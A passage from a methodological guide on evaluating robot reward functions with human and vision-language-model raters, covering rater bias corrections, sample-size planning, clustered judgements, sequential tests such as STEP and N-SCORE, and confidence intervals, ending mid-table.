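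All this assumes that labellers' errors are independent. If a camera angle makes hovering look like holding, all three labellers may get the pair wrong, and voting won't correct the error. A reward function that makes the same mistake will then be scored as correct, so correlated errors can rank the worse of two reward functions higher.

### Vision-language models as raters

Researchers increasingly replace human raters with vision-language models, which can compare thousands of clips without fatigue. In *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), for example, the model first writes a description of each of two robot videos, covering smoothness, progress and visible contact. It then compares the descriptions and has to choose one, with the videos anonymised and randomly assigned to positions A and B. The written descriptions make the choice easy to inspect, but anything they leave out can't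 affect it.

The outcome of a study can depend on whether such a rater is good enough. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, which uses GPT-5 to write a reward, watch the resulting robot and revise the reward. For the final evaluation, GPT-4.1 watched five videos of each policy four times and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot followed the instruction. On four humanoid tasks, RDA had an average alignment score of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for EUREKA, but EUREKA scored higher on the simulator's own measure of success, 0.52 to 0.42. The claim that RDA's robots behave better therefore depends on GPT-4.1's ratings.

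Lee, Subramanian and colleagues chose a different model for the evaluation to reduce bias, which is sensible. But both models come from OpenAI and may share blind spots. RDA had five rounds in which to adapt its rewards to what GPT-5 noticed in the videos, while EUREKA saw only numbers. The advantage may well be real, since EUREKA's humanoid sometimes threw a package that it was supposed to push. Their account of the alignment score describes no comparison with human ratings, however, and a few dozen would have made the claim much stronger. The 60 ratings per task also come from only three training runs. (The scale is puzzling as well. Dividing a score of 1 to 5 by 5 can't give less than 0.2, yet some of the reported averages are zero.)

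*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the stricter rule that a learned judge used as the training reward should not evaluate the final policy, because the policy may have learned to exploit the judge's errors. The same reasoning applies to human labellers, but a learned judge is easier to exploit because it can score every attempt during training.

Several recent studies have compared model raters with people. The results are encouraging, but interpreting them requires knowing how often people agree with each other. In *R³* (2026), three people and three models scored 100 written answers from a model that was learning to reason about robot tasks. The models matched the human majority on 90 to 93 answers, and the average person matched it on 94.7. The human figure is inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. If one of the three people dissented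 on 16 answers, the average would be 94.7, but two people would agree on only about 89 answers on average. Compared with that figure, the models did about as well as a person, although judging written answers is probably easier than judging how a robot moves.

A model can agree with people more closely than they agree with one another. *WorldSolver* (2026) had a model and expert annotators score videos of physical simulations, and reports a correlation of 0.73 between the model and the annotators and 0.62 between annotators. This can happen because annotators' scores contain random error. If two equally noisy annotators have a correlation of 0.62, a judge with no random error would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.62} = 0.79$ with either of them. However, the correlation between annotators comes from only 40 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78, so the difference may be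 due to chance.

Agreement about rankings can hide large errors in the scores. In *WMEval* (2026), three blinded raters and a model scored 126 videos of virtual scenes from five sources. The two rankings were nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.90). But the model gave the best source 0.917 and the worst 0.732, while people gave them 0.904 and 0.505. The model scored bad videos too high, which cut the difference between best and worst by more than half. It also gave two sources the same score of 0.890, while people rated them 0.780 and 0.843.

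RobotArena ∞ shows both the strength and the weakness of using models to rate robot policies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the crowdworkers ranked the six policies in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. Gemini also had the simulator's record of where the robot and the objects were, which isn't available for an ordinary video. In another set of scenes, a policy called Octo scored much higher than its rivals because the target object was in the way when it slowly lowered its arm onto the table, a success that Jangir and colleagues call a coincidence.

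Asking a second model is no substitute for asking people, because two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compared three open models as raters of robot videos and kept the two that agreed best with each other. Wang, Chen and colleagues turned generated videos into robot actions, replayed them in a simulator, and found substantial failures that model raters had missed.

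A model rater is therefore useful for narrowing down many candidates or finding large differences. Researchers still need human judgements of the same clips to support a claim about what people prefer, especially when two policies are close.

### Correcting a model's scores with a human sample

Researchers may not need many reliable ratings if they can use them to correct a larger set of less reliable ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem with simulators, which are cheap to run but somewhat inaccurate. They simulate a policy in many environments and run the real robot in a random subset of them. In that subset, they subtract each simulated result from the real one, then add the average difference to the overall simulated average to correct for the simulator's bias. This method,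 called prediction-powered inference, reduced the number of real trials they needed by 20 to 25%, but they also show a case in which the simulator was too unrealistic to help.

Here the model's answers take the place of the simulations, and the human answers take the place of the real trials. Let $f_k$ be 1 if the model prefers the learned reward's clip in pair $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_k$ be the same for a human rater. If the model judges $M$ pairs and people judge a random $n$ of them, the corrected win rate is

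$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} f_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human sample}} (Y_k - f_k).$$

Suppose the model judges 2,000 pairs and picks the learned reward in 72% of them. People judge 200 of these pairs and pick the learned reward in 63%, while the model picks it in 71% of the same 200. The model's rate is eight points too high on this subset, so subtracting eight points from 72% gives a corrected win rate of 64%.

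This helps more when the model and the raters disagree less often. If the pairs are independent, the 200 human judgements alone have a standard error of 3.4 points. With a model that agrees with people on 80% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points. About 235 human judgements alone would give the same precision, so the model replaces only about 35 judgements in this example. With 90% agreement, the standard error falls to 2.3 points, equivalent to about 430 human judgements.

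The pairs that people judge must be a random sample. If people judge only the pairs on which the model was uncertain, the correction will reflect the model's bias on those pairs and not on the rest. Each comparison of two policies also needs its own sample, because the model's bias may differ from one pair of policies to another.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot completed the task, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on two error rates. Sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of true successes that the model recognises, and specificity $q_0$ the share of true failures. Researchers estimate both from clips that people have also labelled. If the model reports a success rate of $p$, the corrected rate is

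$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a reported success rate of 60% becomes 50% after correction. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in both error rates and in $p$.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same estimated error rates for every policy needs justification. Suppose that two policies both succeed half the time, and the model recognises 90% of successes for each. It also recognises 90% of the baseline's failures, but only 50% of the other policy's, because that robot has learned to hover and its failures look like successes. The reported success rates are then 50% and 70%. Correcting both with the average specificity of 70% gives 33% and 67%, which makes the false difference larger. Correcting each policy with its own error rates would give 50% for both.

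## Planning how many runs, clips and raters to use

A study that collects too few judgements can miss a real preference, even if it asks the right people a fair question. With 20 independent raters, the number who voted on the ICPL jump, a study would get a significant result only 25% of the time if the true win rate were 65%. Thousands of judgements may not help if they all concern the same two training runs. Planning therefore requires calculating how many independent judgements the study needs, and how many independent judgements a given mix of runs, clips and raters is equivalent to.

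### The smallest win rate worth detecting

The required sample size depends on how strong the preference is, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers should plan for the smallest win rate that would change a decision. If training on the learned reward takes an extra week, a win rate of 52% probably wouldn't justify the wait, while 65% might.

A common alternative is to take the effect size from earlier work. The University of Chicago's *How Many Participants Should I Recruit?*, a guide for human-robot interaction researchers, recommends this, and suggests assuming a medium effect if no similar study exists. But small studies exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose the true win rate is 60% and a study has 20 independent judgements. The result is significant only if at least 15 of them favour the learned reward, which happens 13% of the time, so every significant result shows a win rate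 of 75% or more. A second team that plans for 75% will collect 29 judgements and have only a 12% chance of detecting the true 60%.

### From a win rate to a sample size

Suppose that $n$ raters each judge a different pair, independently of one another. If people have no preference, the observed share varies around 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A two-sided 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true win rate is $W$, the share varies around $W$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{W(1-W)/n}$, and 80% of the time it exceeds $W$ minus 0.842 standard errors. The power is 80% when that point coincides with the test's threshold:

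$$W - 0.842\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}} = 0.5 + 1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.842\sqrt{W(1-W)}}{W - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

For 90% power, 1.282 replaces 0.842.

| True win rate | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 75% | 29 | 38 |

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the sample needed. The formula gives slightly too small a number when samples are small, because judgements come in whole numbers and an exact test usually has to use a threshold a little stricter than 5%. This is why fifty tosses of the coin that lands heads 70% of the time gave a power of only 78%, although the table lists 47 as enough for 80%.

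The 80% is a convention. The University of Chicago guide recommends 80% for studies in person and 90 to 95% for online ones, which makes sense when another rater costs a few cents. Researchers should also recruit more people than the table lists. *MOFU* (2025), a study of a fluffy robot that expands and contracts, excluded 64 of its 561 online participants for incomplete or invalid answers. At that rate, a team that needs 85 valid raters should recruit 96.

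### Planning for a precise estimate

Researchers can also choose the sample size based on the precision they want, which doesn't require a guess about the win rate. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, approximate the 95% interval as the observed share plus or minus $1/\sqrt{n}$, for shares between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials. An interval of plus or minus ten percentage points therefore takes 100 independent judgements, five points takes 400, and three points takes about 1,100.

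This is the better approach when a finding of "about equal" would be useful. For example, an engineer who hopes to stop writing rewards by hand may be satisfied if the learned reward is no worse. If a study with 47 judgements observes a win rate of 50%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, which is too wide a range to reassure the engineer. With 400 judgements, the range narrows to between 45% and 55%.

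### How robot researchers have chosen their samples

Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, reviewed papers from two conferences on human-robot interaction from 2019 and 2020. Of 68 papers that reported experiments with people, five reported a power analysis, and only three used it to plan the sample size. Of the five studies in those three papers, four recruited more people than they needed, but the fifth had 49 participants when its power analysis gave a required sample of up to 250. The other two papers calculated power after the experiment. If such a calculation uses the observed difference, it adds no information beyond the p-value, since a p-value of exactly 5% always corresponds to a power of about 50%.

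Reports of tests without human participants often give even less information. In Abuelsamen's survey of robot hands, only 70 of the 113 papers state the number of trials behind a reported success rate.

Three studies from 2025 planned their sample sizes by assuming the same conventional medium effect, $f = 0.25$, where $f$ is the spread of the conditions' average scores divided by the spread of scores within a condition. *MOFU* needed 128 participants in four separate groups for one of its experiments. *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025) needed 21, because it measured each person five times. *Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction with Virtual Characters through Coordinated Robotic Encountered-Type Contact* (2025) combined three groups with repeated measurements and needed 54 for 90% power. It recruited 55 and lost one to technical difficulties. The sample sizes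 differ because the studies used different designs and power targets. All three assumed the same effect, although one studied a fluffy robot, one a robot that helps students with their emotions, and one a robot that touches people in virtual reality. The assumption therefore can't reflect what anyone knew about these particular robots.

With two conditions, $f = 0.25$ means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random rating of the better robot has a 64% chance of being higher than a random rating of the other robot. A medium effect in a forced choice is therefore a win rate of roughly 64%, which takes 98 independent judgements to detect. Bartlett and colleagues calculate that detecting the same effect with ratings from two separate groups takes 64 people per group. With 30 per group, the power would be less than 50%.

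Some populations are too small for this. A care home, for example, may have only 25 residents. Bartlett and colleagues would still allow such a study if the researchers report its power and phrase their conclusions cautiously. They also warn that in an online study with thousands of participants, a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so researchers should report the size of the difference as well.

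### What shared runs, clips and raters cost

All these calculations count people or answers and treat each as independent. *Learning and Blending Robot Hugging Behaviors in Time and Space* (2022), for example, compared learned ways for a robot to hug. Its power analysis called for 20 participants, and 22 took part, with 24 hugs each. The resulting 528 hugs are far from independent if each method was trained only once.

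The loss can be calculated. Suppose researchers train $S$ times on each reward and match each run on the learned reward with one on the baseline. They make $C$ pairs of clips from each matched pair of runs, and $R$ raters judge every pair of clips. Let $y$ be 1 if a rater prefers the learned reward's clip and 0 otherwise. Each judgement is the true win rate plus four deviations:

$$y = W + a_{\text{run}} + b_{\text{clip}} + c_{\text{rater}} + e.$$

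The first deviation, $a_{\text{run}}$, is the same for all judgements of one pair of runs, for example because the baseline's run happened to go badly. Similarly, $b_{\text{clip}}$ belongs to one pair of clips and $c_{\text{rater}}$ to one rater, and $e$ covers everything else. If the deviations are independent, averaging over $k$ values of one of them divides its variance by $k$. The study averages over $S$ values of $a$, $SC$ of $b$, $R$ of $c$ and $SCR$ of $e$, so the variance of the observed win rate is

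$$\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{V_{\text{clip}}}{SC} + \frac{V_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{SCR}.$$

Raters appear in only two of the four terms. Recruiting more of them does nothing about the variation between runs and between clips.

For a worked example, take a true win rate of 65%. A single judgement then has a variance of $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$. Assume that 15% of this comes from runs, 10% from clips, 5% from raters and 70% from the rest. With one run per reward, 10 pairs of clips and 20 raters, the variance of the observed win rate is

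$$\frac{0.0341}{1} + \frac{0.0228}{10} + \frac{0.0114}{20} + \frac{0.1593}{200} = 0.0378,$$

and the standard error is the square root of this, 0.19. The table compares other ways to collect 200 judgements. Its last column gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally precise.

| Runs per reward | Clip pairs per pair of runs | Raters | Standard error | Equivalent independent judgements |
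|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.19 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.10 | 23 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.08 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 0.07 | 48 |
| If all 200 were independent | | | 0.03 | 200 |

With 200 judgements spread over ten runs and one pair of clips from each, a test that allows for the clustering has at best about a 40% chance of detecting a win rate of 65%. A power calculation that overlooks the clustering would give 99%. Ignoring the clustering in the test itself is worse still, because when the two rewards are equally good, the false positive rate would be roughly 40% with ten runs and 70% with one.

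A quick lower bound on the number of runs comes from $\rho$, the share of the variance that runs account for. With $S$ runs per reward, a study is equivalent to at most $S/\rho$ independent judgements, however many clips and raters it uses. If $\rho = 15\%$, five runs per reward give the equivalent of at most 33 judgements. Detecting a win rate of 65% takes 85, which requires at least 13 runs per reward, or 20 with a realistic four pairs of clips per pair of runs and 20 raters. If $\rho = 2\%$, five runs may be enough.

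On a physical robot, starting positions can have the same effect as training runs, as in the T-shirt trials of Kress-Gazit and colleagues. Repeating a trial from the same starting position therefore gives less new information than running it from a different one.

### Dividing a budget between runs and clips

More runs are always better than more clips if they cost the same, but they rarely do. Let $k_{\text{run}}$ be the cost of training one matched pair of runs and $k_{\text{clip}}$ the cost of having all $R$ raters judge one pair of clips. For a fixed budget and number of raters, the variance is smallest when the number of clip pairs per pair of runs is

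$$C = \sqrt{\frac{k_{\text{run}}}{k_{\text{clip}}} \times \frac{V_{\text{clip}} + V_{\text{rest}}/R}{V_{\text{run}}}}.$$

Suppose training a pair of runs costs \$40 and each of 20 raters receives 20 cents per judgement, or \$4 per pair of clips. With the variances above, the formula gives $C = 3$ pairs of clips per pair of runs. A budget of \$520 then pays for ten pairs of runs and gives a standard error of 0.071. With one pair of clips per pair of runs, the same budget pays for 11 pairs of runs and the standard error is 0.080. With ten, it pays for six and the standard error is 0.082. The standard error is not very sensitive to this choice, so a rough idea of the costs is good enough. For a real arm that costs \$1,000 per pair of runs, the best number of clip pairs rises to 15.

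If the raters would tire of judging every pair, each can judge a random subset instead. The formula still holds, with the actual number of judgements in place of $SCR$, as long as every pair receives the same number of judgements and every rater judges the same number of pairs. For the same total number of judgements, having more raters judge fewer pairs each is slightly better, because $V_{\text{rater}}$ is then divided by a larger number.

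### Replacing the assumed shares with a pilot

The 15% for runs was an assumption. A pilot with a few runs, clips and raters can replace it, and the calculation needs only rates of agreement. If the learned reward wins 65% of judgements, two unrelated judgements agree $0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 54.5\%$ of the time. Two judgements that share a run, a clip or a rater agree more often, and half of the excess is the variance due to what they share. A pilot might give these figures:

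| What two judgements have in common | Agreement | Half the excess over 54.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair of clips, different raters | 65.9% | $V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{clip}} = 0.057$ |
| Same pair of runs, different clips and raters | 61.3% | $V_{\text{run}} = 0.034$ |
| Same rater, different runs | 56.8% | $V_{\text{rater}} = 0.011$ |

Subtraction gives $V_{\text{clip}} = 0.023$, and the remainder of 0.2275 is $V_{\text{rest}} = 0.159$. These are the variances used above.

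The pilot's estimate of $V_{\text{run}}$ will be poor because a pilot has few runs. With four runs per reward, the 95% interval extends from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it, even with enough raters and clips to make other noise negligible. With ten runs, it extends from about half the estimate to 3.3 times it. It is therefore wise to calculate the sample size for a pessimistic value of $V_{\text{run}}$ as well as for the best guess.

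Once a study has dropouts, ties or unequal numbers of clips, no simple formula gives its power, but a simulation can. The steps are:

1. Choose the smallest win rate worth detecting and the variances from the pilot.
2. Draw a random deviation for every run, clip and rater, and use them to generate a complete set of artificial judgements. (Programmers usually add the deviations to the log-odds of a preference, so that no probability falls below 0 or above 1.)
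3. Remove some answers at random to imitate dropouts, and run the planned analysis.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, accurate to about two percentage points.
5. Repeat everything with a win rate of 50%. If more than about 5% of these results are significant, the planned analysis is faulty.

*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) applied this idea to its own experiments on how people and artificial agents communicate. Its simulations drew parameters from the range that the data supported instead of fixing them at the best estimates, so the plan for the next experiment accounted for the uncertainty in the first. The goal was stricter than significance because the whole 95% interval had to lie above a zone of negligible differences. For the number of errors in a difficult task, a sample of 25 people would reach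 that goal only 41% of the time.

A pilot may also show that a comparison isn't worth pursuing. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) showed 420 people online videos of a robot asking for help, partly to plan studies of real encounters. According to its power analysis, detecting a difference between a robot that used body language and one that used speech would take 6,902 people. That figure matches a power of 95%, and 80% would take about 4,200. These estimates are very imprecise because the observed difference was well within chance (p = 0.395), so the true one could be several times larger or zero. Still, few researchers would want to recruit thousands of participants to find out.

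### Why early looks inflate false positives

Judgements usually arrive over days, so researchers can test the results before deciding whether to recruit more raters. Doing so raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose 14 of the first 20 raters prefer the learned reward, which gives a p-value of 11.5%. The researchers recruit ten more, and the total becomes 21 of 30, with a p-value of 4.3%. That p-value would be correct if they had planned for 30 raters from the start. But they would have stopped at 20 if the first result had been significant, so the learned reward had two chances to beat an equally good baseline by luck.

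If researchers look at the data twice, at equally spaced points, and stop at the first result significant at the 5% level, the false positive rate is about 8%. It rises to 14% with five looks and 19% with ten. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the number of looks in advance and dividing the 5% among them, for example by testing at the 1% level at each of five looks. This keeps the overall false positive rate within 5%, but it is somewhat stricter than necessary because the looks share most of their data.

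Snyder and colleagues developed a more efficient method called STEP for comparing the success rates of two robot policies. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an overall false positive rate. STEP spreads that rate evenly over the trials, so with 50 trials and a 5% limit, each trial adds 0.1 percentage points to the permitted risk. Before the trials begin, a computer lists every possible pair of success counts for the two policies after each trial. It then selects as many of these pairs as it can as stopping points, while keeping the total risk of a false positive within the amount permitted by that trial.

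Snyder and colleagues compared an early and a late version of a towel-folding policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. With STEP, they could have stopped after 19 trials of each. If they had allowed up to 500 trials, they would have stopped after 23, so the higher maximum would have added only four in this case. In simulations, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods and stayed within the 5% limit, whereas repeated use of an ordinary test did not.

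Small differences still take many trials to detect, whatever the stopping rule. When the same researchers ran a policy called Octo in two versions of a toy kitchen, it succeeded in 59% and 68% of 100 trials, and none of the sequential methods reached a decision. If those were the true rates, a confident answer would take about 500 trials, while robot evaluations typically use 10 to 60.

### N-SCORE, a test in the form of a bet

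STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a task that the robot completed. The idea is easiest to follow as a bet. A gambler starts with $X_0 = 1$ and bets repeatedly that the new policy is better. After each trial, the fortune changes to

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\right),$$

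where $r_1$ is the new policy's score, $r_0$ the baseline's and $\xi$ the stake, a number from 0 to 1. If the new policy is no better, the gambler can't expect to gain, whatever the stake. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the new policy is better. For a false positive rate of 5%, the evaluator stops and declares the new policy better as soon as the fortune reaches $1/0.05 = 20$.

Ville's inequality guarantees an error rate of at most 5%. If the new policy were no better but more than 5% of gamblers still reached 20 and stopped there, their fortunes alone would bring the average across all gamblers above $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. That is impossible, because the average started at 1 and can't grow in a fair or unfavourable game. The guarantee holds at every moment, so the evaluator may check the result after each trial. The published theorem is worded as a limit on the probability that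 the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better, but the proof establishes the usual limit, on the probability of declaring it better when it isn't.

For a simplified version with human judgements, let $r_1 = 1$ and $r_0 = 0$ when a rater prefers the learned reward, and the reverse otherwise. With a fixed stake of 0.5, each win multiplies the fortune by 1.5 and each loss halves it. After 15 wins in 20 judgements, the fortune is

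$$1.5^{15} \times 0.5^{5} = 13.7,$$

which is short of 20. An ordinary one-sided test planned for 20 judgements would give a p-value of 2.1% for the same result, and the difference is the price of being allowed to look at any time. The order doesn't affect the final value, but it does affect whether the fortune reached 20 along the way. If the first eight raters all preferred the learned reward, the fortune was already 25.6 and the study could have ended there. If the five losses came first, it never exceeded 13.7. (This test looks for a difference in one direction. To allow for both, researchers can run a second bet on the baseline and require a fortune of 40 from either.)

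With a stake of $\xi$, a win followed by a loss multiplies the fortune by $1 - \xi^2$, so equal numbers of wins and losses shrink the fortune, and a larger stake shrinks it more. For a win rate of $W$, the fortune grows fastest with a stake of $2W - 1$. At a win rate of 75%, the best stake is therefore 0.5, and the fortune takes about 23 judgements to reach 20. If the true win rate is 60%, the same stake makes the fortune tend to shrink, even though the learned reward is better. N-SCORE avoids this by recalculating the stake after every trial from the scores so far. The stake for a trial must not depend on that trial's result.

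Snyder and colleagues replayed the TRI team's recorded trials to see how early each test would have stopped. The trials covered five simulated tasks and five real-robot tasks. If a test reached no decision on a task, the task counts as using all of its trials.

| Test | Simulated rollouts | Real-robot rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
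| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, progress scores | 598 | 286 |

N-SCORE with progress scores needed 70% fewer simulated rollouts than the fixed plan and 43% fewer real ones. Most of this saving comes from the richer scores, because N-SCORE was slower than STEP when both used only success or failure. An older betting method needed 260 rollouts on the real robots, slightly fewer than N-SCORE. N-SCORE's clearest advantage over that method was on noisy rewards. In one comparison of two learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum, N-SCORE needed 267 trials per algorithm, while the older method needed 677. Using progress scores to save rollouts also changes the question being tested, since a policy can make more progress on average without finishing the task more often.

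N-SCORE and STEP both require independent trials. Counting the answers of 20 raters who watched the same two clips as 20 trials would break the guarantee, just as it would in an ordinary test. In a study of reward functions, it is safer to count each new pair of training runs, judged by new raters, as one trial. The share of raters who prefer the learned reward becomes $r_1$, and the remaining share becomes $r_0$. If 14 of 20 raters prefer it, $r_1 - r_0$ is 0.4, and a stake of 0.5 multiplies the fortune by 1.2. The researchers then train the next pair of runs only if the fortune is still below 20, which saves computing time as well as raters.

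## Confidence intervals and significance tests for one comparison

The analysis estimates the win rate from the raters' judgements and gives a range of win rates consistent with the data. Any statistics package includes the formulas, and most errors come from applying them to judgements that aren't independent.

### Fifteen votes out of twenty

Ma and colleagues asked 20 graduate and undergraduate students which of two humanoids they preferred. One was trained on a reward that GPT-4 had revised after a person's comments, and the other on the best reward that EUREKA had found by itself with speed as the only goal. The students had no part in the research, and their knowledge of reinforcement learning varied widely. Each watched one video per reward, in random order. Fifteen preferred the humanoid trained with human feedback, although it ran about a quarter slower (5.58 against 7.53).

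The published result is the bare count, without a test or an interval. The natural test is the exact binomial test, which treats each vote as a coin toss, as in the coin example. If people have no preference, all $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences of 20 votes are equally likely. The number of sequences with 15 or more votes for the feedback version is

$$15{,}504 + 4{,}845 + 1{,}140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21{,}700.$$

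A vote of 15 to 5 the other way would have been just as surprising, so we double this:

$$p = \frac{2 \times 21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} = 0.041.$$

That is barely significant at the 5% level. If one student in the majority had voted the other way, we would also have to count the 38,760 sequences with exactly 14 votes, and the p-value would be 0.115.

A confidence interval is less jumpy. The textbook version takes the observed share $\hat{p}$ and adds and subtracts $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. This works badly in small samples. If all 20 students had agreed, it would run from 100% to 100%, as if 20 votes could settle the matter completely. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from the true win rate $W$ instead of the observed one. It contains every $W$ for which

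$$|\hat{p} - W| \le z\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $W$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 15 votes out of 20, the Wilson interval is $(0.846 \pm 0.213)/1.192$, or 53% to 89%. For 14 votes, it is 48% to 85%. Only the first result is significant at the conventional 0.05 level, but the intervals show that the two results mean nearly the same thing. For a unanimous vote, the interval is 84% to 100%.

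The intervals in the coin example came from the exact method, whose interval contains every win rate that an exact test would not reject. Here it gives 51% to 91%. This is slightly wider than the Wilson interval because the exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible win rate, whereas the Wilson method's coverage is close to 95% on average and sometimes a little below it. Either method is fine if the researchers choose it before they see the votes.

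Kress-Gazit and colleagues illustrate a Bayesian alternative, which gives the probability that a hypothesis is true, as many people wrongly think a p-value does. They assume beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then update on the data. Two of their pancake policies succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts, and the calculation gives an 11% chance that the second is better. With the same success rates and ten times as many attempts, that chance would be close to zero. The same method applied to the EUREKA vote gives a 98.7% probability that most people prefer the slower humanoid. These probabilities are easy to understand, but they depend on the starting assumption and, like the exact test, require independent votes.

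### What one pair of clips leaves untested

Like the vote on the ICPL jump, these numbers apply only to the two videos shown. Ma and colleagues don't report how many training runs they did for either video, how they picked the rollouts or exactly what they asked.

If training runs and clips account for the same shares of the variance as in the planning example (15% and 10%), twenty votes on one pair of clips carry about as much information as three and a half independent judgements. A Wilson interval calculated with that number of judgements runs from 28% to 96%. The real shares could be larger or smaller, and the votes can't be used to estimate them because variation between pairs can't be measured from a single pair.

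The choice of baseline also limits the conclusion. EUREKA's ordinary search tries 16 rewards in each of five rounds and repeats this five times, so the fastest humanoid came from the best of about 400 rewards scored on speed. The feedback version tried one reward per round, and a person commented on the resulting gait. The vote is decent evidence that these students preferred another gait to the fastest one, but weaker evidence for human comments as a method, since a search that scored both speed and stability might have produced a gait they liked just as much.

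### When judgements share a pair of clips

With several pairs of clips, researchers can measure the variation that a single pair hides. Suppose that 12 raters each judge the same ten pairs, and every clip comes from a different training run. The votes for the learned reward, out of 12 for each pair, are

$$12,\ 11,\ 11,\ 10,\ 9,\ 7,\ 5,\ 4,\ 2,\ 1.$$

The total is 72 out of 120, a win rate of 60%. If we treat the 120 judgements as independent, the p-value is about 0.04 and the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 68%.

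But these votes don't look like 120 independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Twelve such tosses would give 7.2 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, whereas the number of votes for the learned reward has a standard deviation of 4.0 between pairs. Raters mostly agree about which clip in a pair is better, and the learned reward's clip is clearly better in some pairs and clearly worse in others. The study therefore has only ten observations from which to estimate how often new training runs would come out well.

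The simplest remedy is to reduce each pair to its share of votes and analyse the ten shares. Their mean is 0.60 and their standard deviation 0.333, so the t-statistic is

$$t = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.333/\sqrt{10}} = 0.95.$$

With nine degrees of freedom (the number of pairs minus one), the p-value is 0.37, and the 95% interval runs from 36% to 84%. The 120 judgements give about as much precision as 22 independent ones would.

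A t-test assumes that the shares are roughly normally distributed, which these are not. A sign-flip test does not need that assumption. If the two rewards are equally good, each pair's result was equally likely to be reversed, with 11 votes to 1 becoming 1 to 11. The ten results can be flipped in 1,024 combinations. In 408 of them, the total is at least as far from an even split as the observed 72 to 48, so the p-value is 0.40, close to the t-test's result.

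Researchers should average results within each training run, not just within each clip. Suppose the ten pairs had come from only five matched pairs of runs, two from each, with neighbouring numbers in the list coming from the same pair of runs. Averaging those neighbours leaves five shares. The win rate is still 60%, but the p-value rises to 0.56 and the 95% interval runs from 17% to 103%. The upper limit above 100% is a sign that five clusters are too few for the t-test's approximation when they differ this much.

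*Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of pooled ratings. In the paper's system, RoboForge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designs a reference motion and a reward, watches the trained robot and then revises one or both. One baseline stops after the first round of training. Fifty-seven people rated videos of four robots on 19 tasks, such as a kick, a handstand or a sad walk, on a scale from 1 to 5. RoboForge averaged 3.97 and this baseline 3.60. The paper reports standard deviations for the individual ratings, but no significance test or confidence interval for the difference.

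Each method received 271 ratings. If these were independent, the gap of 0.37 would be about four standard errors, with a p-value below 0.001. But each method had only one final policy per task. Li and colleagues break the averages down by robot and by type of task (walking or other skills), which gives eight differences. These range from −0.23 to +1.18, and a t-test on them gives a p-value of about 0.09. This check is rough because the eight groups contain different numbers of tasks. A test on the 19 task differences would be better. The gain may well be real, since it is largest where the first round of training had gone badly, but it is much less certain than it would be with 271 independent ratings per method.

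### What goes wrong with few clusters

Averaging by cluster accounts for how few clusters there are, but the resulting tests have low power. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way when there are many clusters, 2.78 with five and 12.7 with two, and it can't be computed with one. A two-sided sign-flip test on five clusters can never be significant at the 5% level, because even if all five favour the learned reward, the p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%.

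Five pairs of runs can still be enough for a t-test if the difference is similar from pair to pair. Both studies in this table have a win rate of 70%.

| Win rates of the five pairs of runs | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|
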